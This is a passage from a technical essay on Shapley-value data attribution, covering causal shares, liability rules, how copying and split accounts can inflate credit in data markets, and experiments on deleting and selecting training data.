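Braham and van Hees objected to the Shapley value's additivity. They argue that combining two games creates a different structure of causes, so there is no reason to expect the causal shares to add up. Ferey and Dehez defend additivity with the example of a lake in which three polluters harm two separate fish farms, where each polluter should pay the same whether a court settles the two claims together or separately. This is a good argument for dividing money, or credit for a test score that is a sum over questions, but a weaker one about what caused a single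 event, which was the subject of Braham and van Hees's objection.

Both measures also depend on the choice of players. In the toxin example, one firm dumped the first and third toxins and another dumped the second. Braham and van Hees add up the shares of each firm's actions, giving 4/5 and 1/5. If the firms themselves were the players, the first firm's Shapley value would be 1 and the second's 0, because the first firm's dumping would always be enough. Document B has a share of 1/6 as a player, but if the players are websites, and one hosts A and C while another hosts B, the second website's share is 0. A document can therefore count as a cause when the website that published it does not.

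### Can one thing be more of a cause than another?

Defenders of fractional credit can reply that whether a page was a cause is a separate question from how much credit it gets. Each of the 1,000 pages was a cause, and each gets one thousandth of the credit because one total is divided among them. The small fraction doesn't mean that the page was only slightly a cause.

This reply doesn't require causation to come in degrees, which philosophers dispute. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that it does, and that much everyday thinking relies on the idea, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Sartorio (2019), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that the appearance of degrees is an illusion that can be explained away. A reply to her, *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, argues that she hasn't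 given enough support for this claim. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a post about her article, Sartorio describes how some theorists of war hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. If causal contributions don't come in degrees, that argument needs another basis.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, accept that many practices seem to need degrees of causation, but argue that other things that come in degrees can meet that need. They also argue that "degree of causation" does not refer to any single thing.

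The three-document game gives some support to Braham and van Hees's second claim. Document A's share is 1/3, 3/5 or 2/3, depending on which measure in the table is used. They also discuss a measure by Chockler and Halpern that counts how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the count is k, the event's score is 1/(k + 1), so the measure doesn't divide a total. A, B and C all score 1/2, because removing one other document is enough. If each of 1,000 pages is sufficient on its own, each scores 0.001, as before, but if the model needed all 1,000, each would score 1.

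Each of these numbers measures something definite. A Shapley value, for example, is an average marginal contribution whether or not causation comes in degrees. But it is a mistake to treat one of these numbers as the amount of causation without giving a reason to prefer it to the others.

### Paying for the damage

The distinction between being a cause and having a share works well for compensation, and the law already uses it. Where liability is joint and several, the owner of the lodge can recover the whole loss from Rosaria, who can then claim Vincenzo's part from him. Rosaria is liable for the whole loss because she is a cause of it, and her share of one half matters only for dividing the loss between her and Vincenzo. If Vincenzo has no money, she may end up paying for the whole lodge.

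The distinction doesn't determine which shares to use. If three people caused $900,000 of damage in the same way as the three documents, they would owe $600,000, $150,000 and $150,000 under the Shapley value, and $540,000, $180,000 and $180,000 under the measure that Braham and van Hees prefer. Neither measure accounts for blame. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the unlawful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed, stays silent. Their measure gives the two officers equal causal shares, but Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer more responsible because he had the authority to stop the killing.

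Economists also judge liability rules by whether they encourage people to take care. In an example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms can pollute a river. Pollution from either firm alone would kill 70 fish, and pollution from both would kill 100. Each firm could prevent its own pollution at a cost equal to the value of 49 fish, so it is best for both to do so, at a total cost equal to the value of 98 fish.

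Under the but-for test, each firm pays for at most 30 fish when both pollute, since 70 would have died anyway. A firm that expects the other to pollute will therefore find it cheaper to pollute too. Under the Shapley value, each firm pays for 50 fish, the average of 70 and 30. This costs more than prevention, so neither firm has a reason to pollute.

Lando and Schweizer prove that this works in general if the injurers act at the same time, anyone who takes due care pays nothing, and the others together pay for all the harm they have added. Liability based on the NESS test also meets these conditions, as do some cruder ways of dividing the whole loss. The result is a good reason to prefer either rule to the but-for test, but it doesn't support one set of fractions over another.

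The two rules can hold different people liable when one mistake offsets another. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The untreated patient gets worse but survives. Under the NESS test, the nurse is liable for the setback and the doctor is liable for nothing, because the patient would have gone untreated whatever the doctor had prescribed. Under the Shapley value, the doctor pays, because the calculation includes the death that would have followed if the nurse had given the drug. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value partly because it can account for such offsetting effects.

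The reasoning about liability doesn't carry over directly to paying people for useful training data. Suppose two authors could each write an article that is worth 1 to a developer and costs 0.4 to write, and a second article on the same facts adds nothing. If they split the value by Shapley shares, each earns 0.5 when both write. That is more than the cost, so both have a reason to write, although one article would have been enough. In the liability case, good incentives depend on making careless people pay, whereas here the same division rewards an author for unnecessary work.

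### Explaining the behaviour and stopping it

If causal status has to be reported separately from the share, most of the objection still holds when the goal is explanation. "This page was enough by itself, and so were 999 others" fully describes what the page did without the fraction, while a score of 0.001 leaves out both facts. Attribution software that returns only a ranked list of Shapley values doesn't report causal status, so its users are likely to read the ranking as an explanation. In the earlier example, that would lead them to the page about dairy farms before any of the 1,000 pages that made the false claim.

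The fractions can still help once someone has identified the group. A reader learns more from "These 1,000 pages together account for all of the credit, and any one was enough" than from a list of 1,000 causes. Showing that any one page was enough requires a separate test.

Someone who wants to stop the behaviour by deleting data needs the but-for test, which checks whether deleting a page would change the answer. For each of the 1,000 pages, the test correctly shows that deleting that page alone would not. It would be a mistake to infer that the pages weren't causes, or that deleting all of them would change nothing. The solution is to apply the test to a set of pages, in this case by checking whether the model would still make the claim without any of the 1,000. NESS status shows which pages might belong in such a set, but neither it nor the fractional share shows how many have to be deleted.

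### The same problem inside the model

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have a similar difficulty. They often switch off one component, such as a neuron, or replace its activity with what it would have been on a different input, and see whether the model's output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method systematically misses redundant causes. If either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum, switching off just one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters.

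Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, using a step-by-step search because there are too many to try them all. Another suggestion is to switch on components that are normally inactive, as well as switching off active ones. The equivalent for training data is adding a document to a dataset that lacks the others, as well as removing it from the full dataset. The Shapley value already includes both comparisons.

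The argument's logic applies unchanged to training examples, but the evidence for redundancy is different. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one remains detectable. Repeated text in training data, however, is well documented. Lin and colleagues' marked images are a clear case of overdetermination in a training set, although the researchers planted them.

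Redundancy can also hide a cause more easily when researchers retrain a model than when they switch off a component in a finished one. If they remove a document and retrain, the model can learn the same claim from the remaining documents, whereas switching off a component leaves the other parameters unchanged.

Researchers have found backup components in language models, which become active when another component stops working. Mueller expects a search that tests one component at a time to find the main component and miss the backup. That is right if the backup restores only part of the output, but if it restores all of it, the search would miss both. Similarly, when a model trains on copies of a document at different times, In-Run Data Shapley may credit mainly the first copy, and leave-one-out may credit neither.

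Mueller argues that if researchers accept missing a few causes to keep the search manageable, the causes they miss will not be a random sample, because a model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The same concern applies to training data, where removing documents one at a time is most likely to miss the sources of claims that appear on many pages.

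## Who should get the credit when data are copied?

A claim can appear on many pages because several people wrote about it independently, or because others copied one person's page. The Shapley values are the same either way, since they depend only on what a model learns from each coalition. This matters most when credit determines payment, because people can then earn money by copying.

Suppose a single page is enough to produce a behaviour worth 1, so its author gets all the credit. Somebody else then posts k copies of it. The k + 1 pages are interchangeable, so each gets 1/(k + 1), and the copier gets

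k/(k + 1)

Someone who copies a page once gets half of the credit, and someone who posts nine copies gets 90%, although the model behaves exactly as before. If the players were people instead of pages, the copier would get half however many copies they posted, because all of their pages would count as one player.

Copying can also shift credit to the copier when no single example is enough on its own. Zheng and colleagues consider a data packager, a company that collects data from creators and sells a model trained on them. Their result about copying an entire training set, which they call uniform attribution over redundant data, implies that a packager that duplicates every example once gets half of the total credit.

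### Copying takes credit from bystanders

In the three-document game, A names Canada, while B and C imply it only together. If we add A′, a copy of A, then B gets credit only when C comes first and B second, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. B's value therefore falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and so does C's. A and A′ split the remaining 5/6 equally, so each gets 5/12.

If A's author posted the copy, their total credit rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the gain comes entirely from B and C. If somebody else posted it, the credit of A's author falls from 2/3 to 5/12. Either way, B and C lose 1/12 each. With ten identical copies of A, B and C would get only 1/132 each.

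Copying data doesn't always increase their total credit. In an earlier example, a page was useful only to a model that had also trained on a large body of general text. If that text is a player, the page gets 1/2, but two copies of the page get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. A copy gets credit only in orders where it comes before the other copies, so copying puts more weight on small coalitions. This raises the total for data that contribute most to small coalitions and lowers it for data that depend on other data to be useful.

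Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games in which a player's marginal contribution never grows as more players join. They call a payoff rule replication-robust if a player can never increase their total payoff by posing as several players with identical data. They prove that the Shapley value is not replication-robust in these games.

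The Banzhaf value is harder to exploit by copying. Each copy contributes only when all the others are absent, so with k extra copies their combined value is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original value. One extra copy leaves the total unchanged, and three extra copies halve it. But if a rival posts one copy of an author's page, the author's own value is halved.

### Paying less for similar data

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) designs a market where shops might sell records of foot traffic to companies that want to predict demand. Each buyer pays for the gain in accuracy, and the market treats the data streams as players and divides the revenue among them. The researchers want this division to be robust to replication, meaning that a seller can't raise her total payment by more than a small amount by offering copies of her own stream. The Shapley value doesn't have this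 property. If two sellers offer identical streams, each gets 1/2 of the revenue, but if one of them adds a copy, her share rises to 2/3.

One remedy is to reduce a data stream's Shapley value according to how similar it is to the other streams on sale. In a simple version, the market halves a stream's payment for every other identical stream. A seller who adds k copies then receives k + 1 payments, each at most 1/2ᵏ of her original payment. Since k + 1 is never more than 2ᵏ when k is a whole number, copying can't raise her total, provided her data never lower the accuracy.

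Making the market robust to replication means it no longer pays out all the revenue. With two identical streams, each seller gets 1/4 of the revenue and the other half goes to nobody. Agarwal and colleagues show that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out everything and be robust to replication. If it pays out everything and treats identical streams equally, each of three identical streams gets 1/3, so a seller who secretly owns two of them gets 2/3.

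The guarantee also applies only to sellers who copy their own data. Suppose the owner of a unique dataset gets 1, and an outsider then submits a copy. Under the simple penalty each gets 1/4, so the outsider still profits. The owner loses more than under the ordinary Shapley value. A rival could submit copies just to reduce someone else's income.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) calls the penalty a heuristic and proposes a different market, in which sellers also have learning tasks. This market would exclude people who have only data to offer, such as most authors.

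### Putting the originals first

Zheng and colleagues propose Asymmetric Data Shapley, which sorts the data into ordered classes and averages each example's marginal contribution only over orders in which earlier classes come first. If the originals form one class and the copies a later one, an original's credit is its average marginal contribution to other originals. A copy gets credit only for what it adds once all the originals are present.

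Within each class, every order counts equally. The total credit of class k is

v(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ) − v(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ₋₁)

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the classes. Adding a later class therefore never changes the credit of an earlier one, and all the credits still add up to the total. In the game with four documents, A gets 2/3, B and C get 1/6 each, and A′ gets nothing.

This method gives up the symmetry axiom, since identical documents can get different amounts. It also requires someone to know which document came first. If a copier registers A′ as the original and A as the copy, A′ gets 2/3 and A gets nothing. The copier would then get more credit by faking the date than by copying under the ordinary Shapley value, where A′ gets 5/12.

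Zheng and colleagues simulated a packager with 500 images of handwritten digits and a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the packager copied the images once and then twice, its share of the ordinary Shapley credit grew each time. Under the asymmetric rule, the creators' total stayed the same and the packager got only the small change in accuracy that the copying caused. (Copies do affect this classifier, because they take up places among the five nearest neighbours.)

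The researchers also let the packager add 500 images it had made by rotating, shifting or rescaling the originals. Ordinary Shapley values again moved credit from the creators to the packager, whereas asymmetric values gave the packager credit only for the improvement. Both results follow from the formula for class totals, so they illustrate the rule but don't test whether it is fair.

In another experiment, which tests the scores better, Zheng and colleagues removed the lowest-valued derived examples from three datasets and retrained. Accuracy rose more with asymmetric Shapley values than with ordinary ones. This makes sense because the task was to choose which derived examples to add to the originals, and asymmetric values measure how much each one adds to them.

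The ordering is harder to justify when the later data aren't copies. In a further simulation, three contributors supplied traffic records from July, August and September. Zheng and colleagues consider it fairer that the July contributor's credit stays the same when the other records arrive. But suppose either the July or the August records alone would raise accuracy by 10 points, and both together would raise it by 12. The ordered rule gives the July contributor 10 points and the August contributor 2, just because the July records came first. The ordinary Shapley value gives each of them 6.

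### Grouping submissions before valuing them

Providers can also gain credit without copying anything, by splitting their data between accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two providers whose data are useful only together, so each gets 1/2. One provider then splits its data between two accounts, and the data from both are necessary. Each of the three accounts now gets 1/3, so the provider with two accounts gets 2/3.

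Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can give every account exactly its Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by using several accounts. This one example is enough to prove it, because the first requirement already fixes all the payments. With n necessary providers, one that splits its data between k accounts multiplies its credit by

nk / (n + k − 1)

The formula is the same when each of n providers is sufficient alone and one of them submits its data k times.

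Their solution, the quotient semivalue, changes the players before it calculates any credit:

1. Link submissions that seem to be the same thing, using evidence such as matching text, similar content, or a shared source or owner.
2. Treat each connected set of submissions as one cluster, and reduce it to a standard form, for instance by keeping one copy of each duplicate.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
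4. Divide each cluster's credit among the accounts in it.

Extra accounts and copies can't change the provider's payment if they leave the clusters, their standard forms and the provider's total share of each cluster unchanged. This holds for every semivalue.

The guarantee depends on the evidence. Burnat and Davidson tested it on an artificial classification task with eight providers, each with 60 examples. They measured the gain from cheating as the cheating provider's total payment divided by what it would have received honestly, so a gain of 1 means cheating made no difference.

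| How the provider cheats | Shapley value of each account | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splits its data between three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Comparing datasets for similarity reveals copies, but not when one person has split a dataset across several accounts, because the parts resemble each other no more than they resemble other people's data. Preventing splits requires evidence about who owns the accounts.

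Wrongly merging unrelated providers can be worse than not grouping at all. In another test, the researchers started from the true clusters and added false links between different providers at a rate of 40%. When the accounts in each cluster shared its credit equally, the cheating provider's gain was 2.46, compared with 1.71 under ordinary Shapley values. Removing 40% of the true links instead raised the gain only to 1.13.

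The false links probably did so much damage because they put most accounts into one large cluster, where equal shares give the most to whoever has the most accounts. In the main experiment, paying every account the same amount gave a similar gain of 2.39.

Splitting credit by the number of examples each account had contributed, after removing duplicates, worked better than splitting it equally. At a false-merge rate of 20%, the gain was 1.38, compared with 1.80 for equal shares. But this method requires deciding who owns an example that several accounts have submitted.

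The result also depends on the similarity threshold. On a collection of film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 brought the gain down from 1.90 without grouping to 1.01. A threshold of 0.50 merged too much and 0.95 missed the near-copies, so both did slightly worse than no grouping, with gains of 2.02 and 1.92. The researchers made the near-copies by adding small random changes to the numbers that represent each review, so the test doesn't show that the same thresholds would catch real paraphrases.

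Burnat and Davidson suggest combining clusters with another method that protects against splits. After removing duplicates, the market values each remaining unit separately and pays each provider the sum for its units. Moving units between accounts then has no effect. But if the units are documents, a provider could still gain by cutting one necessary document into two necessary halves and collecting two shares.

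### When there is no original

Suppose instead that A and A′ come from two people who established the same fact independently. If we use the simple version of the similarity penalty and treat only A and A′ as similar, the rules divide the credit as follows.

| Rule | A | A′ | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Similarity penalty | 5/24 | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 |
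| Asymmetric, with A first | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Clusters, with equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The penalty reduces both authors' credit because they agree with each other, and it doesn't restore what B and C lost. If ten independent pages would each suffice, each would get 1/5,120 of the credit instead of 1/10, so nearly all the revenue would go unpaid.

The asymmetric rule needs an order, and here the only available order is publication date. Ordering by date gives the second author no credit for honest work. Putting both documents in the same class avoids this, but it brings back the ordinary Shapley values, which reward copying.

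Clusters give the most reasonable result in this case. The two authors split what one of them would have received, and B and C lose nothing. But the payments would be the same if A′ were a copy. Burnat and Davidson point out that a market with only the submissions and account names can't distinguish two independent authors from one person with two accounts.

The original copying problem can therefore return inside the cluster. If a copier submits A from k accounts and the cluster's credit is split equally between those accounts and the author's, the copier gets k/(k + 1) of it, as before. Grouping protects B and C, but it gives A's author no extra protection unless the market knows who owns the accounts. Even then, a copier with one account gets half of the cluster's credit.

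The choice of groups also determines how much everyone else gets. If the market puts B and C in a cluster too, because they state the fact only when combined, there are two sufficient clusters worth 1/2 each, and each of the four documents gets 1/4. The Shapley axioms don't help choose between this grouping and the one in the table, because they apply only once the players are fixed.

The evidence is also likely to be unreliable for independent documents. Two pages can state the same fact in very different words, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with reworded test problems. A threshold loose enough to link those pages might also link pages that only share a topic. Since clusters are connected sets, a chain of moderately similar pages could put documents with little in common in the same cluster.

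Grouping therefore answers the question when the groups follow known ownership or copying. Without that knowledge, whoever chooses the groups makes much of the decision about credit before anyone calculates a Shapley value.

### Which units would people pay for?

Recent proposals for language-model data mostly use large units. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* makes whole data sources the players, on the ground that buyers and sellers typically set prices for a seller or a dataset. The price it proposes for a source is

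base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines measures of text quality with estimates of the source's contribution, including its Shapley value. The market sets β, which determines how much quality affects the price.

This formula can reward copying even if the score falls. Submitting a source m times multiplies the number of tokens by m, while the last factor can fall at most from 1 + β to 1. The price therefore rises whenever m exceeds 1 + β, unless the market removes duplicates before it counts tokens.

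In the paper's small test with five artificial sources, the researchers duplicated the noisy text. This moved the noisy source up in rankings by quantity, but did not change which source had the highest combined score. The researchers tested only how the scores rank the sources, not how much the noisy source would earn.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue that no single form of attribution can suit everyone. They propose that creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies negotiate what to attribute in each field, for a single output or a whole dataset.

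Some payments could go through blanket licences, which might not require credit for individual documents. If a publisher sold such a licence for a fixed fee, duplicate articles wouldn't raise its income, although it would still have to decide how much to pay each writer. Writers would still need individual credit to be recognised for their work, because a payment to the publisher can't build their reputation as experts.

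Wührl and colleagues also hold that common facts, such as that grass is green, need no attribution, while newsworthy claims do. This distinction doesn't depend on how much a page changed the model, and it would settle some of the cases that have no original source. A thousand pages that independently give the origin of a well-known cheese might deserve no credit, but a reporter who discovered that a producer had lied about the origin would have a claim to it.

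## Do the scores predict what happens when data are removed or selected?

Retraining a model on changed data can test whether a score correctly predicts the effect of the change, although it can't determine who deserves payment. The simplest prediction of the effect of deleting several examples is the sum of their scores.

Suppose again that ten examples contain the same claim, and the utility is 1 if the model states it and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the utility falls when someone deletes some of the examples and retrains the model.

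| Examples deleted | Loss if any one is enough | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Loss if the model needs all ten | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If any one of ten examples is enough to produce a behaviour, the leave-one-out effects add up to 0, which correctly predicts no change unless all ten are deleted. The Shapley values add up to 1, which correctly predicts the loss from deleting all ten, but they overestimate the loss from deleting fewer. In general, with m sufficient examples, deleting m − 1 of them changes nothing, although their Shapley values suggest a loss of (m − 1)/m.

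No other scores would fix this. To predict the effect of deleting any nine examples, the scores in every group of nine would have to add up to 0. Each example belongs to nine of the ten such groups, so adding the ten sums together gives nine times the total score, and the total would have to be 0. But the total has to be 1 to predict the effect of deleting all ten.

### Tools for language models

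Software for language models commonly adds up single-example scores. Quirke and colleagues do this in their library because calculating exact Shapley values would take too many training runs. But adding up even exact Shapley values would predict a loss of 0.9 from deleting nine of ten examples that are each sufficient on their own.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar library that runs on models with up to 110 billion parameters. The paper describes influence functions as local approximations of the effect of removing an example, and puts Data Shapley in a separate family.

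The usual test of summed scores is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and predict each new model's output by adding up the scores of its training examples. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Quirke and colleagues ran this test with GPT-2, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. The average correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the test loss. It was 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, which use rougher approximations.

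MAGIC's result is strong evidence that the effects of removing training examples can add up almost perfectly on ordinary text. But tests on random subsets rarely cover overdetermination, because a random half of the data almost never leaves out all ten copies of a claim. A method that gave every copy a score of zero would lose little accuracy on such a test.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked leave-one-out estimates more directly. LoRIF is a form of influence functions that compresses the stored gradients, which makes it practical for large models. The researchers took 1,024 training passages and chose 50 of them at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2-small once on all the passages and once more for each of the 50 chosen passages, with only that passage removed, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed had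 the same starting parameters and the same batches, apart from the deleted passage.

They averaged each passage's effect over 50 seeds and compared the measured effects with the predicted ones for 487 test passages. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Both methods do much better than chance but get much of the order wrong. Some of the error may come from noise that remains in the measured effects after averaging. The experiment also deleted only one passage at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effect of deleting several equals the sum of their individual effects.

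In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted groups of passages from a collection of 232,585. For each of ten test passages, they retrained without the training passages with the highest LoRIF scores, and separately without those with the lowest. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

| Passages deleted | Change in perplexity after deleting the highest scores | Change after deleting the lowest scores |
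|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deleting passages also shortens training, but by the same amount in both columns, so their difference comes from the choice of passages. Quirke and colleagues report a similar result for a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mostly biosecurity text. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

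Both experiments are good evidence for using these rankings to decide which data to delete, but they don't show how much someone has to delete to end a particular behaviour. A ranking can correctly put nine copies of a claim at the top, and deleting all nine will still change nothing if a tenth copy remains further down the list.

### Choosing data from the values alone

People often select data by keeping the k examples with the highest Shapley values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* points out that this method uses the sum of a subset's values as a guide to its utility.

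In the paper's example, a test set covers three kinds of data equally, and three owners have data to offer. In the first case, each owner has a different kind. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have the same two kinds, and owner 3 has the third. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but any pair is equally good in the first case, while the best pair in the second must include owner 3.

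| Owners selected | Utility if each has a different kind | Utility if 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The paper proves more generally that, for any list of Shapley values and any two subsets, one utility makes the first subset better and another makes it worse, though both produce exactly those values. With three or more training examples, the only exception is comparing all the data with no data, because the values add up to the difference in utility between the two. In the worst case, someone who knows only the values can therefore do no better than chance at picking the better subset. The same is true of leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values.

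This result covers every conceivable utility, including many that no learning algorithm would produce, so it doesn't mean that selection usually fails. The paper also identifies a class of utilities for which keeping the top k is the best choice for every k:

v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all i in S)

Each example has a fixed weight wᵢ, w₀ is a constant, and f never decreases. Swapping an example for one with a higher weight never lowers the utility of any coalition, so the Shapley values rank the examples in the same order as their weights.

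A single claim with ten copies, each sufficient on its own, fits this formula if each copy has a weight of 1 and f jumps from 0 to 1 when the total weight reaches 1. The formula can't fit two claims with two copies each. Let a₁ and a₂ state one claim, let b₁ and b₂ state the other, and let the utility be the number of claims the model learns. The pair a₂ and b₂ has a higher utility than a₁ and a₂, so b₂ must have a higher weight than a₁. But a₁ and b₁ have a higher utility than b₁ and b₂, so a₁ must also have a higher weight than b₂, which is a contradiction. All four examples have a Shapley value of 1/2, and two picked at random have a one in three chance of stating the same claim.

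The researchers suggest fitting a function of this form to the utilities already measured while estimating the Shapley values. They tried this on 200 versions of each dataset with different proportions of wrong labels. Selection usually worked better when the fit was better, but results varied widely when the fit was poor, so a poor fit gave little indication of how well selection would work. They are less confident that the fit can be compared between unrelated datasets.

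### Why wrong labels are easier to find

Another theorem in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* explains why Data Shapley is good at finding wrong labels. Suppose k examples are clean, the rest are bad, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers any coalition's utility. Then no bad example has a higher Shapley value than a clean one, and the k clean examples are the best training set of size k.

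This condition is plausible for randomly flipped labels, and it can hold even when the bad examples are redundant. Suppose ten pages make the same false claim, and any one of them is enough to lower the utility by 1, with no further loss from the others. Each page then has a Shapley value of −0.1, which is below that of every harmless page. Leave-one-out gives each false page 0, so it would miss them all. But with 1,000 such pages, each value is −0.001, which may be too small to distinguish from zero when training runs are noisy.

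The researchers flipped different proportions of the labels in several datasets and trained logistic regressions. At each subset size, they compared the examples with the highest Shapley values against 50,000 random subsets. When no labels were flipped, the Shapley subsets were only slightly better than an average random subset, or worse. When many labels were flipped, the Shapley subsets came close to or beat the best random subset.

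The researchers measured accuracy on the same data they had used to calculate the values, which should make Shapley selection look better than it is. So the poor results without flipped labels are more convincing than the good results with flipped labels.

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments with flipped labels and the later comparisons of semivalues support using low scores to find examples to check, correct or delete. The experiment in which a language model trained faster after researchers removed texts with negative In-Run values also supports this use. These results are weak evidence for using high scores to choose a small training set. Once the bad examples are gone, most of the rest help, and a good choice depends mainly on how much the chosen examples overlap.

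### Choosing examples that cover different groups

Bai and Zhi calculate what this overlap costs. Their model, described earlier for its zero leave-one-out effects, divides the data into groups of interchangeable points. The selection theorem adds these assumptions:

1. All r groups are the same size and contain at least two points.
2. Missing any group costs the same amount, ρ.
3. The right answer depends only on which group an item belongs to.

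Every point then has the same Shapley value, so choosing the k highest values means choosing k points at random. In a large dataset, one random pick misses a given group with probability 1 − 1/r, and k picks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/r)ᵏ. The expected number of groups with at least one chosen point is therefore

r × [1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ]

With ten groups and ten picks, random choice covers about 6.5 groups on average. Greedy selection covers all ten, because it always picks the point that adds most to those already chosen. The Shapley selection therefore falls about 3.5ρ short of the greedy one. The two perform equally well with one pick and almost equally well with 30, when random choice misses only 0.4 groups on average. The gap is largest when the number of picks is close to the number of groups.

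The theorem applies to any fixed list of scores that doesn't use information about the groups. A more accurate estimate of each point's value wouldn't help, because the exact values are all equal. Greedy selection would help, because it recalculates each point's contribution after every pick instead of using a fixed list.

The assumption that groups are equal in size matters. In the dataset with nine unique points and a group of 91 interchangeable ones, Shapley values rank the unique points first if every group is equally important. The nine top-ranked points then cover nine of the ten groups, while nine random points cover about 1.8 on average.

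Bai and Zhi tested the theory on artificial data with ten classes. They compared Data Shapley with greedy selection by facility location, which is designed to make every point in the pool similar to at least one chosen point. With ten picks, Data Shapley covered 6.0 classes on average and greedy selection covered 9.7. A simple classifier trained on the chosen points was right 61.5% of the time with Data Shapley, 60.1% with random selection and 89.5% with greedy selection. With 50 picks, it was right 92.4% of the time with Data Shapley and 94.2% with greedy selection, so the gap between them had shrunk from 28 percentage points to 1.8.

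They also used photographs, which they represented with features from a pretrained vision model. In the next table, the number of picks equals the number of classes, and the Shapley values are exact for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Classes covered (of 10) | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Classes covered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% | 6.3 | 26.5% | 64.0 |
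| Highest Shapley values | 43.3% | 5.3 | 24.5% | 60.3 |
| Highest Shapley values in each class | 68.2% | 10.0 | 36.3% | 100.0 |
| Greedy | 77.9% | 9.0 | 39.1% | 76.7 |

Selecting the examples with the highest Shapley values worked worse than random selection on both datasets. Using the same scores to select the highest-valued examples within each class worked much better, so the main problem was the lack of variety in the selected set.

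Choosing equal numbers from each class is impossible without labels. On three collections with about 100 classes each, greedy selection without labels was 8 to 20 percentage points more accurate than random selection. The other scores tested measured how unusual or typical each photograph was, and both did worse than random selection. The gain from greedy selection is evidence for covering the groups, but it doesn't show how far Data Shapley falls short, because Bai and Zhi didn't include Shapley values here.

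Greedy selection can only cover groups that the model's features separate. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the type of bird and the type of background define four groups. The features mostly reflected the background, and 100 greedy picks covered only about two groups. With 20 picks, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 21–23% for methods designed to cover the data, 36% for random selection and 43% for choosing equal numbers of each type of bird. Choosing equal numbers from all four groups gave 67%, but that requires knowing the groups in advance.

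Greedy selection can also fail when the pool contains bad data. When Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-100 pool, corrupted photographs made up 97% of the greedy picks because they were so different from the rest. Accuracy fell to 1.1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Using a measure of typicality to remove unusual photographs first, then selecting photographs to cover the rest, gave 38.7% accuracy, compared with 15.6% for random selection. Data Shapley's success with wrong labels suggests that low Shapley values could also identify which photographs to remove.

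### Pruning with a limit on each test item

Pruning shrinks a training set by removing the least valuable examples. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, show why pruning by Shapley value can fail. In their model, as in Bai and Zhi's, the points in a cluster are interchangeable and split its credit equally. If the clusters are equally useful, each point in the largest cluster gets the least credit, so pruning removes that whole cluster before removing any points from the smaller ones.

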